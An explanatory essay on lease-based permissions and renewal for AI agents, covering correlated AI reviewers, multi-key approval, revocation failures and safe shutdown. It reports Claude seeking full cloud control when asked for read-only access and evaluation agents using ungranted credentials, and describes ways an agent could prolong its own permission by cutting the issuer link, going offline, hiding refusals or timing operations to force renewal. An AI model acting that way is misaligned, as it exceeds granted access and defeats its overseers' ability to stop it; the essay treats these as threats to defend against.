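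People who tire of permission requests also find ways to avoid them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A manager who has to renew the purchasing agent's permission 31 times a day will soon want an "always allow" button too. If she gets one, the permission no longer lapses. She would probably do better to review what the agent bought once a day or once a week and then decide whether the work should go on.

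Many organisations already make such decisions in periodic access reviews, where managers go through their staff's permissions every few months and confirm or remove each one. In interviews for a 2014 study, Pooya Jaferian, Hootan Rashtian and Konstantin Beznosov found that the difficulties included scale, technical complexity and human error. They then tested a new review screen with 340 participants, who were faster than with existing products in five of seven tasks but more accurate in only one. The share of permissions that managers confirm is as ambiguous as the 97%, since managers should remove little from a list with few outdated entries. A company can learn more by adding a few entries that managers ought to remove and counting how many they catch, as long as approving a planted entry has no effect.

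### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer can do better than a tired person. Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to a classifier, an automated check that can block the agent's actions. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions. Inside Anthropic, it also caught Claude trying to get a role with full control of a cloud account after somebody had asked it to set up read-only access to billing data.

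Using both checks would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just six that the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands the classifier missed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company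 or shared an architecture. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a reviewer model from another vendor helps less than one might hope.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of an agent's mistakes that a reviewer would miss. A second experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring that share, by using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family. These were exam questions, not permission decisions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But since agreement rose with accuracy, there is little reason to expect newer models to err more independently.

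A reviewer built on the agent's own model is the extreme case of a reviewer that isn't independent of the agent. If the model misreads an invoice when it acts as the agent, it will often misread the same invoice when it acts as the reviewer. A planted instruction that works on the agent is likely to work on the reviewer too, and an update from the model's provider can change both on the same day.

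Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all read the same material. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, names this problem after the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as whether the purchasing agent is reliable, and let R be the reports already received. A new report Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I is the information that Z gives about Θ to someone who already knows R. Bara had language-model agents report on invented documents, and combined the reports as though they were independent. With one report, the range that this method gave for the true value was right 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it was right 26% of the time, because each repetition made the method more confident and the range narrower. When Bara held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate sources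 from 1 to 16, the problem disappeared.

Under simplifying assumptions (normally distributed errors of equal size, with the same correlation ρ between every pair), m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.719 between the errors that an agent made in repeated readings of one document. At that value, five readings are worth about 1.3 independent readings, and no number of readings is worth more than 1.4. Bara's documents were synthetic and the correlation will differ for other models and tasks, but the ceiling exists for any ρ above zero.

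If five reviewers each miss 11% of bad renewals (the classifier's miss rate in Anthropic's study) and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only 1.1%. If all five make the same errors, the vote misses 11%, as one reviewer would. Five copies of one model that read the same report will be much closer to 11%.

Comparing the texts of the reviews won't show how many sources they draw on. Bara tested whether a filter that groups similar reports could be used to count the sources behind them. Rewording the reports changed the filter's average count by 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04. A company therefore has to record where each reviewer's information came from.

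Better information also improved Anthropic's classifier. Apollo Research, a British company that tests the safety of AI systems, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For the purchasing agent, two reviewers, one with the warehouse's records and one with the bank's, would probably be more useful than five who have only the agent's own report.

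### Misuse by whoever controls the root

None of these checks on the agent protects the company from the person who controls renewal. Suppose the purchasing manager sets up a supplier in her cousin's name and renews the agent's permission while it buys from him. The agent stays within its budget and does what its principal authorised, so a reviewer that checks only whether it followed its instructions will find nothing wrong. Someone outside the manager's control, such as the finance director who renews the manager's own permission, has to see the orders.

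An insider can also keep control from everyone else. In July 2008, San Francisco officials found that Terry Childs, a city network engineer, was the only person with the administrator passwords to the city's main computer network. He refused to hand them over, so the network kept running but nobody else could administer it. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor after more than a week in jail, and a jury convicted him in 2010. A company faces the same danger if one person holds the only key that can renew an agent, although the agent would at least stop when a short lease expired.

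The more agents one party can renew, the more power it has over everybody who relies on them. If the finance department renews every agent in the company, it can also refuse to renew the agent that audits the finance department. A vendor that renewed agents for thousands of customers could stop all of those agents at once, by mistake or under pressure from a government. Keeping the power to renew outside the agent prevents the agent from keeping itself running, but it doesn't ensure that whoever holds the power uses it well.

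### Three approvals out of five

The usual way to limit a keyholder's power is to require signatures from several keyholders, and *ERC-8370* recommends this for the guardian's key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people or organisations each hold a key, and any three of them must sign a renewal. This prevents any one holder from renewing the agent's permissions alone, while still allowing renewal if one holder is absent.

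The following calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the works named here. Suppose each approver is available 95% of the time and an attacker has compromised each with a probability of 1%. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three approvers are available is

10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.9988

and the chance that an attacker controls at least three is

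10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

Approval is therefore available about 99.9% of the time, and the attacker has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling a majority of approvers. With a single approver, approval would be available 95% of the time, and the attacker would have a 1 in 100 chance of controlling it. It is unusual for a security measure to improve both availability and security, as this scheme does.

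Both improvements depend on the approvers being independent. Suppose one company controls two of the five keys, so that they are available together and an attacker who compromises one has both. The chance of a compromised majority then rises about thirtyfold. If the company controls three keys, it can renew or block renewal regardless of what the other two approvers decide.

| Who controls the keys | Approval available | Attacker controls a majority |
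|---|---|---|
| One approver, one key | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| Five separate approvers | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One party has two of the five keys | 99.3% | 1 in 3,400 |
| One party has three of the five keys | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| Five separate approvers with a shared login system | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, five separate approvers sign in through the same login system, and an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over that system and with it all five keys. Each approver's total risk is still 1%. Although only a tenth of that risk is shared, a compromised majority is about a hundred times as likely as with five fully separate approvers. The row assumes that the login system never locks the approvers out.

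Something similar happened to Ronin, a blockchain network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine machines, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. In November 2021, the organisation that ran a fifth machine let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022, they obtained all five approvals and took cryptocurrency worth about 600 million dollars. If the permission had expired when the arrangement ended, they would have had only four approvals.

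Approvers can also become unavailable together. Staff use the master key for the internet's domain names to sign new material at a ceremony, normally held every three months, where at least three of seven keyholders must be present. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped most of the keyholders from travelling. Several sent their safe-deposit keys to the staff, who signed nine months of material at once. This kept the system running, but it gave fewer people more control and delayed the next decision.

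A majority rule also protects against compromised approvers much better than against inattentive ones. If each of the five approvers independently refused a dangerous renewal only 13.6% of the time, like the testers in Anthropic's study, at least three of them would approve it 98% of the time, compared with 86% for a single approver. Voting strengthens whichever answer each voter is more likely to give, so a majority of poor reviewers does worse than one of them alone.

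The company could still require only three signatures but let any one objection block the renewal. If all five approvers respond, the dangerous renewal gets through 48% of the time. An approver who is away doesn't hold anything up. However, any one approver can stop the agent, maliciously or by mistake. With the same 1% risk for each approver, there is about a 5% chance that an attacker controls at least one of the five and can block the renewal.

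## When renewal is refused or cannot be obtained

At 10:00 the purchasing manager refuses to renew the agent's permission. Its current token is valid until 10:15, and she expects the agent to buy nothing after that. But her refusal changes nothing inside the agent. It keeps running and can still send orders, which fail only if a gate rejects them.

### What a refusal needs from the gate

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment. Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

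Suppose the ordering service checks tokens on its web interface but also reads orders from a spreadsheet in a shared folder. If the agent can write to that folder, it can keep ordering after 10:15 without a token. Or the gate may check every order but run on a machine where the agent has administrator rights. The agent can then delete the rule that rejects expired tokens.

The gate should be small because its flaws are easy to miss. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that an unwanted way in doesn't show up in normal use, since people doing ordinary work rarely try improper routes. They therefore wanted protection mechanisms simple enough to inspect line by line. Likewise, the 31 successful renewals in a working day show that the gate accepts valid tokens, but not that it rejects expired ones. To test that, the company has to let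 a permission lapse on purpose and see whether the next order fails.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend fail-safe defaults, a principle they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the system denies access unless specified conditions are met. A gate that follows it keeps a list of current permissions, so a fault that empties the list stops every agent. If the gate instead kept a list of agents that the manager had stopped, the same fault would let every agent through.

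The principle also applies when the gate can't verify a permission, for example because the issuer doesn't respond or the token is unreadable. Rejecting orders in such cases exposes the fault quickly, because staff whose supplies don't arrive will soon complain, whereas it may go unnoticed for months if the gate accepts them. The drawback of rejecting by default is that a broken issuer also stops agents that should continue.

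### Wrong clocks and stored decisions

A gate can meet all of these requirements and still accept an expired token because its clock is wrong. Suppose the clock is ten minutes slow:

| Actual time | Gate's clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 09:50 | The manager refuses to renew the token, which ends at 10:15 |
| 10:15 | 10:05 | The token has expired, but the gate still accepts it |
| 10:25 | 10:15 | The gate starts to reject the agent's orders |

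A clock ten minutes fast would stop the agent at 10:05, which loses ten minutes of work but doesn't let the agent overrun. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in file caches. A slow clock on a workstation is dangerous because the workstation may keep using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. A fast clock on the server is also dangerous because the server may change a file while a workstation is still using its copy. A fast workstation clock or a slow server clock only causes extra traffic. Agents face a danger like that of the fast server clock if the company starts a replacement once the old lease should have ended, because a fast clock on the machine that starts it can leave two agents buying at once.

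Gray and Cheriton note that leases work even if clocks disagree on the time of day, as long as the clocks' drift has a known limit, because the server can state the term as a duration. A duration suits a gate that receives the lease directly from the issuer, but not one that receives it from the agent, because the agent could deliver it late.

Stored decisions can also outlast a permission. Suppose two gates save time by reusing answers for five minutes without checking the token's own end time:

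1. At 10:14 the first gate asks the issuer about the token, hears that it is active, and stores the answer until 10:19.
2. At 10:15 the token expires.
3. At 10:18 the second gate asks the first, which replies from its stored answer. The second gate stores this reply until 10:23.
4. At 10:19 the first gate starts to reject the agent's orders.
5. At 10:23 the second gate does too.

Each gate keeps its answer for only five minutes, but together the gates extend the permission by eight minutes. Storing the token's expiry time with the answer and discarding both at that time prevents this.

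### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

If the manager wants to stop the agent before 10:15, her decision has to reach the gates. The danger covered so far is that the message gets lost. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show that a revocation can also arrive safely and still stop nothing. They divide its path into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
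2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gate that might accept the agent's requests starts to reject them.
6. None of the agent's requests takes effect during a stated period afterwards.

Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gate enforces it and nothing further takes effect. They treat any earlier stage only as progress towards completion.

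In their main experiment, eight gates held stored permissions, and two receivers passed revocations to four gates each. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a network rule cut one of them off from its gates. The researchers then sent 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. In each of 30 rounds, all 112 calls that went to the cut-off gates took effect. After the researchers removed the rule and the revocation reached the gates, none of the calls in a new batch took effect. A second run on separate machines gave the same numbers. The share of 112 in 225 follows from how the researchers assigned calls to gates, so it doesn't show how often such faults happen in practice.

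Another test used a live AI agent that chose each step after seeing the last result. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the gates enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, all of which failed. When the receiver only stored the revocation, the agent made 344 more calls over 20 runs, and 145 of them changed a file or a database. The test covered one small model and ten tasks.

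Successful and failed revocations look identical through the first four stages, so a monitor that covers only those stages can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight cases they constructed, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that required confirmation from every gate wrongly passed five, some because an action had taken effect anyway.

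Sending the message by a second route may not help either. In an earlier test, the issuer's software could deliver a revocation by two routes, but once a receiver had acknowledged it by one, the software treated it as delivered and stopped offering it by the other. The decision to retry therefore has to depend on confirmation from the gates.

A short lease would have limited the damage in these experiments. If the stored permissions had expired after 15 minutes and each gate had checked the time, the gates that were cut off would have started rejecting calls on their own.

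### Work already under way

Suppose every gate now works and rejects the agent's orders from 10:15. Orders the gates accepted at 10:14 may still be on their way. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar dilemma, in which the owner of a file withdraws a user's access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to hold sensitive data, but cutting the user off immediately may badly disrupt the work.

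Zhu and Wang look for the point of commitment, the decision after which an action needs no further permission. If the gate sends an order straight to the supplier, that point comes when the gate accepts the order at 10:14. If the company instead queues the order until noon and checks it again then, the point moves to noon.

The second check also needs a rule for orders that were proper at 10:14. The manager may have refused renewal because the project ended, in which case yesterday's toner order may still be welcome, or because she discovered fraud. Cancelling by default is safer, provided that she or someone else with authority can choose to keep a particular order. The agent shouldn't decide which of its own orders to keep.

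Delegated work is harder to stop because it may be running on somebody else's machine. Under both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is cooperative, meaning that the receiving system can accept a request to cancel without guaranteeing that the work has stopped. As in Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action may still go through unless the service has blocked the old grant.

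Checking each service separately can miss a message between two of them. The first service may report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and the second may report that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. Both reports are true when they are made, yet work remains. Zhu and Wang therefore give every handoff a unique identifier and require a record of its dispatch and another of its outcome. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

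Some transactions are half finished when the permission ends. If an agent reserves toner at 10:14, must confirm the purchase by 10:30, and loses its permission at 10:15, the gate rejects the confirmation, but the reservation stays in place and the supplier may charge for it. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the service first puts up its barrier, then issues a receipt for every affected action it accepted before that. One test included an action accepted before the grant was withdrawn and another accepted between the withdrawal and the barrier. The system confirmed the shutdown only after it had receipts for both.

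The receipts show the company what is left to deal with, but they don't undo anything. The manager can cancel or complete the reservation under her own permission, or hand the job to a colleague.

All of this requires the supplier's cooperation. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can't list its outstanding work or enforce a barrier, no outside observer can always tell correctly whether the work has ended. Many suppliers' systems probably can't do either. If an order must not go through after a refusal, the company can best protect itself by keeping the order in its own queue until the last moment.

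### Removing the agent's identity

An agent whose permission has ended may still have an account from which to request a new one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent whose credentials have been revoked can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other organisations. If somebody has compromised the agent, these remain a dormant threat.

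South describes the removal of an agent much like the departure of an employee:

1. The company deletes the agent's record in its central identity service, which also invalidates its credentials.
2. The identity service notifies every connected organisation.
3. Each organisation removes the agent from its lists of permitted users.
4. Somebody takes over or closes whatever the agent owned, such as its stored files.

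Standard software for deleting an employee's accounts already exists, but its extension to agents was still experimental when South wrote. South recommends the Shared Signals Framework for notices between organisations. Liu and colleagues' main experiment used the same framework to send revocations, and a receiver stored the notice while its gates kept accepting calls. A partner's acknowledgement therefore doesn't show that the partner has removed the agent.

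The company can't inspect or edit a partner's lists. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share. Inside one organisation, the company can remove its agent everywhere. Where several organisations follow agreed rules, each controls only its own part, so the rules need to specify how quickly a partner must remove an agent and how the partner proves the removal. On the open internet, there may be no agreement the company can invoke.

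South wants the identity permanently removed. But a partner that erases every trace of it can't recognise the agent if somebody registers it again under the old name. It is safer to keep the identifier on record, marked as permanently closed. The company also needs that record to trace which sub-agents received permissions from the agent.

### Credentials that nobody granted

Renewal controls only permissions that somebody issued. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems and used credentials that nobody had granted them. A renewal authority can't refuse to extend a permission it has no record of, and a fixed key that an agent finds in an old settings file has no expiry date to enforce.

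The purchasing manager's refusal has the same limit. If the agent has found a colleague's password and logs in with it, the gate accepts the login as the colleague's. Short terms help a little, because a stray credential is useless once it expires. Whoever has the power to renew, the company also has to keep credentials where agents can't reach them and restrict which systems an agent can contact.

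### How long a lease should last

Shorter leases require more renewal work, but longer ones give an unwanted agent more time. Gray and Cheriton measured this work for their file server. When a workstation had to check with the server at every use, the checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. A ten-second lease cut total traffic by 27%, to only 4.5% more than with leases that never ended, so longer terms could save very little more.

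Short leases slow responses more over longer distances. In Gray and Cheriton's model, when a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, responses were 10.1% slower with a ten-second lease than with one that never expired, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease.

If nobody changes the files, the number of messages the server handles is

2NR / (1 + R·t_c)

where N is the number of clients, R is how often each one uses a file, and t_c is the term on which a client can rely. The first use after a lease ends takes two messages, a request and a reply. The new lease then covers another R·t_c uses on average.

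The formula also fits an issuer whose agents renew at their first action after a lease ends. As an invented example, let 1,000 agents each take four actions a minute:

| Lease | Messages per minute at the issuer | Average further actions per agent after a decision to stop it | Most further actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a check at every action) | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 381 | 10 | 20 |
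| 60 minutes | 33 | 120 | 240 |

The five-minute lease removes 95% of the traffic. A one-hour lease would save another 348 messages a minute, fewer than six a second, but would let a refused agent take twelve times as many actions. If renewal only means exchanging messages, five minutes is clearly the better choice here.

If a person had to decide each renewal and each review took one minute, the five-minute lease would keep about 190 reviewers busy and the hourly lease about 17. A program should therefore handle routine renewals at that scale.

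A lease can also be too short to be useful. Gray and Cheriton show that if delays use up the whole term before the workstation can rely on it, the server still has to wait for the lease to end when somebody changes a file, but the lease saves no time. Similarly, if the manager usually takes ten minutes to answer a request, a five-minute lease that needs her approval will keep lapsing while she decides.

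### When the issuer is down

Short leases make agents depend heavily on the issuer. Suppose the issuer fails for ten minutes and the 1,000 agents renew at evenly spread times, each just as its lease ends. With five-minute leases, all 1,000 agents stop for an average of 7.5 minutes, losing 125 hours of working time in total. With hour-long leases, about 167 agents stop for an average of five minutes, losing about 14 hours in total.

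Renewing early protects an agent against short outages. If an agent renews its hour-long lease every 30 minutes, it has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so a ten-minute outage doesn't affect it. It still has to stop within an hour of its last approval. But renewing early requires about twice as many renewals and lengthens the average overrun. When the manager decides to stop an agent, its lease has 45 minutes left on average instead of 30.

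A second issuer can take over when the first fails, but it needs a record of every refusal. If the manager's refusal at 10:00 reached only the first issuer, the agent could apply to the second and get another 15 minutes. An agent that could disable the first issuer could get around a refusal this way on purpose. The two issuers should therefore share their records of refusals, and the second should renew nothing when it can't confirm that its copy is current.

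When the issuer restarts after a failure, it may have lost its record of the leases it granted. Gray and Cheriton's file server stores only the longest term it has granted and waits that long before allowing any changes. An issuer could do the same before giving an old agent's budget to a new one. The wait would be five minutes with five-minute leases and an hour with hour-long ones. The issuer should also be able to handle a surge of requests, because after a ten-minute failure all the agents with five-minute leases will apply at once.

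### Agents that work offline

Some agents have to work without a connection. Suppose a version of the purchasing agent orders spare parts from the stores of a ship that is offline for two days. A 15-minute lease would expire soon after departure, so the manager has to grant a permission for the full 48 hours, and a gate on board has to enforce it by its own clock. If she revokes the permission on the first day, the revocation won't reach the gate until the ship reconnects.

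She can limit the damage in other ways. South recommends credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, so that the possible harm is known even if a revocation comes late. With 20 orders of at most five units each, the agent can't spend more than 100 units, however fast it works. The gate itself has to keep the count, in a place where restoring the agent from a checkpoint won't reset it. If the agent also writes orders to suppliers on land, these will wait until the connection returns. The company should check them against the manager's latest decision before it sends them.

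An agent could also go offline to avoid a refusal. If a lost connection automatically turned a 15-minute permission into a 48-hour one, an agent that could switch off its own network link could give itself two days. The manager should therefore grant the longer permission before the ship leaves, for stated dates, and the gate should never apply it just because the connection is lost.

### Stopping without doing harm

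South gives the example of an agent that manages a city's water supply within set limits on reservoir levels and pressure. If its permission lapses while a pump is filling a reservoir, the gate will reject its next command, even if that command is to stop the pump. Similarly, an agent whose permission lapses while it is moving customer records between two databases may leave half of them in each.

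One possible remedy is a grace period, during which the gate accepts an expired permission because it can't reach the issuer. But an agent that can overload the issuer or cut the connection can start the grace period itself, and so extend its own permission. For that agent, a five-minute permission with 55 minutes of grace is effectively an hour-long one. If the grace period restarts with every failed attempt to reach the issuer, it never ends while the issuer stays unreachable. It should run only once, from the permission's original end time, and stop at the absolute end.

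A refusal also has to override the grace period, so the gate must be able to distinguish a refusal from an outage. The gate has to contact the issuer itself, because an agent that requests its own renewals and reports the results can receive a refusal at 10:15 and tell the gate that nobody answered. An agent that can block the gate's connection to the issuer can still hide a refusal until the grace period runs out, so the company should choose a grace period that it would accept as part of an ordinary lease.

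Another option is to leave the agent with reduced permissions. After 10:15 the purchasing agent might still look up existing orders but place no new ones. The agent can't renew itself unless a remaining permission lets it recover what it has lost, as it might by editing the spending record that the issuer consults or starting a sub-agent with a new grant. Letting it ask the manager for more time is harmless as long as it can't also answer the request. The reduced permissions also need an end time, because read access alone can do damage if the agent passes on what it reads.

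For the water pump, neither of these is enough, since somebody has to bring it to a safe state. The company can prepare a safe stop in advance, a short, fixed sequence of actions that begins when the permission ends. Ideally, a separate controller carries it out. The controller might slow the pump, close the valve and alert an engineer without using the agent, so the agent has no shutdown to prolong.

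If only the agent can do the closing work, as may be true of the half-moved records, the gate should allow a fixed list of actions, each only once, before a deadline. An open-ended permission to "finish safely" would let the agent decide when it had finished. With a fixed list, the agent might still do the closing work badly, but it couldn't extend that work into more ordinary work.

A safe stop also creates an opportunity for an agent that wants to continue. It could start a delicate operation just before each renewal, so that the manager faces a choice between approving and causing damage. The gate can prevent this by comparing times before an operation starts. If the operation takes up to d minutes, a safe stop takes up to s, and the lease ends at e, the gate should allow a start at time t only if

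t + d + s ≤ e

If the lease ends at 10:15, an eight-minute transfer that needs two minutes to stop safely can start no later than 10:05. A 20-minute transfer doesn't fit into a 15-minute lease, so the company has to divide it into steps with safe stopping points between them, or have the manager approve a longer lease for that one job before it begins.
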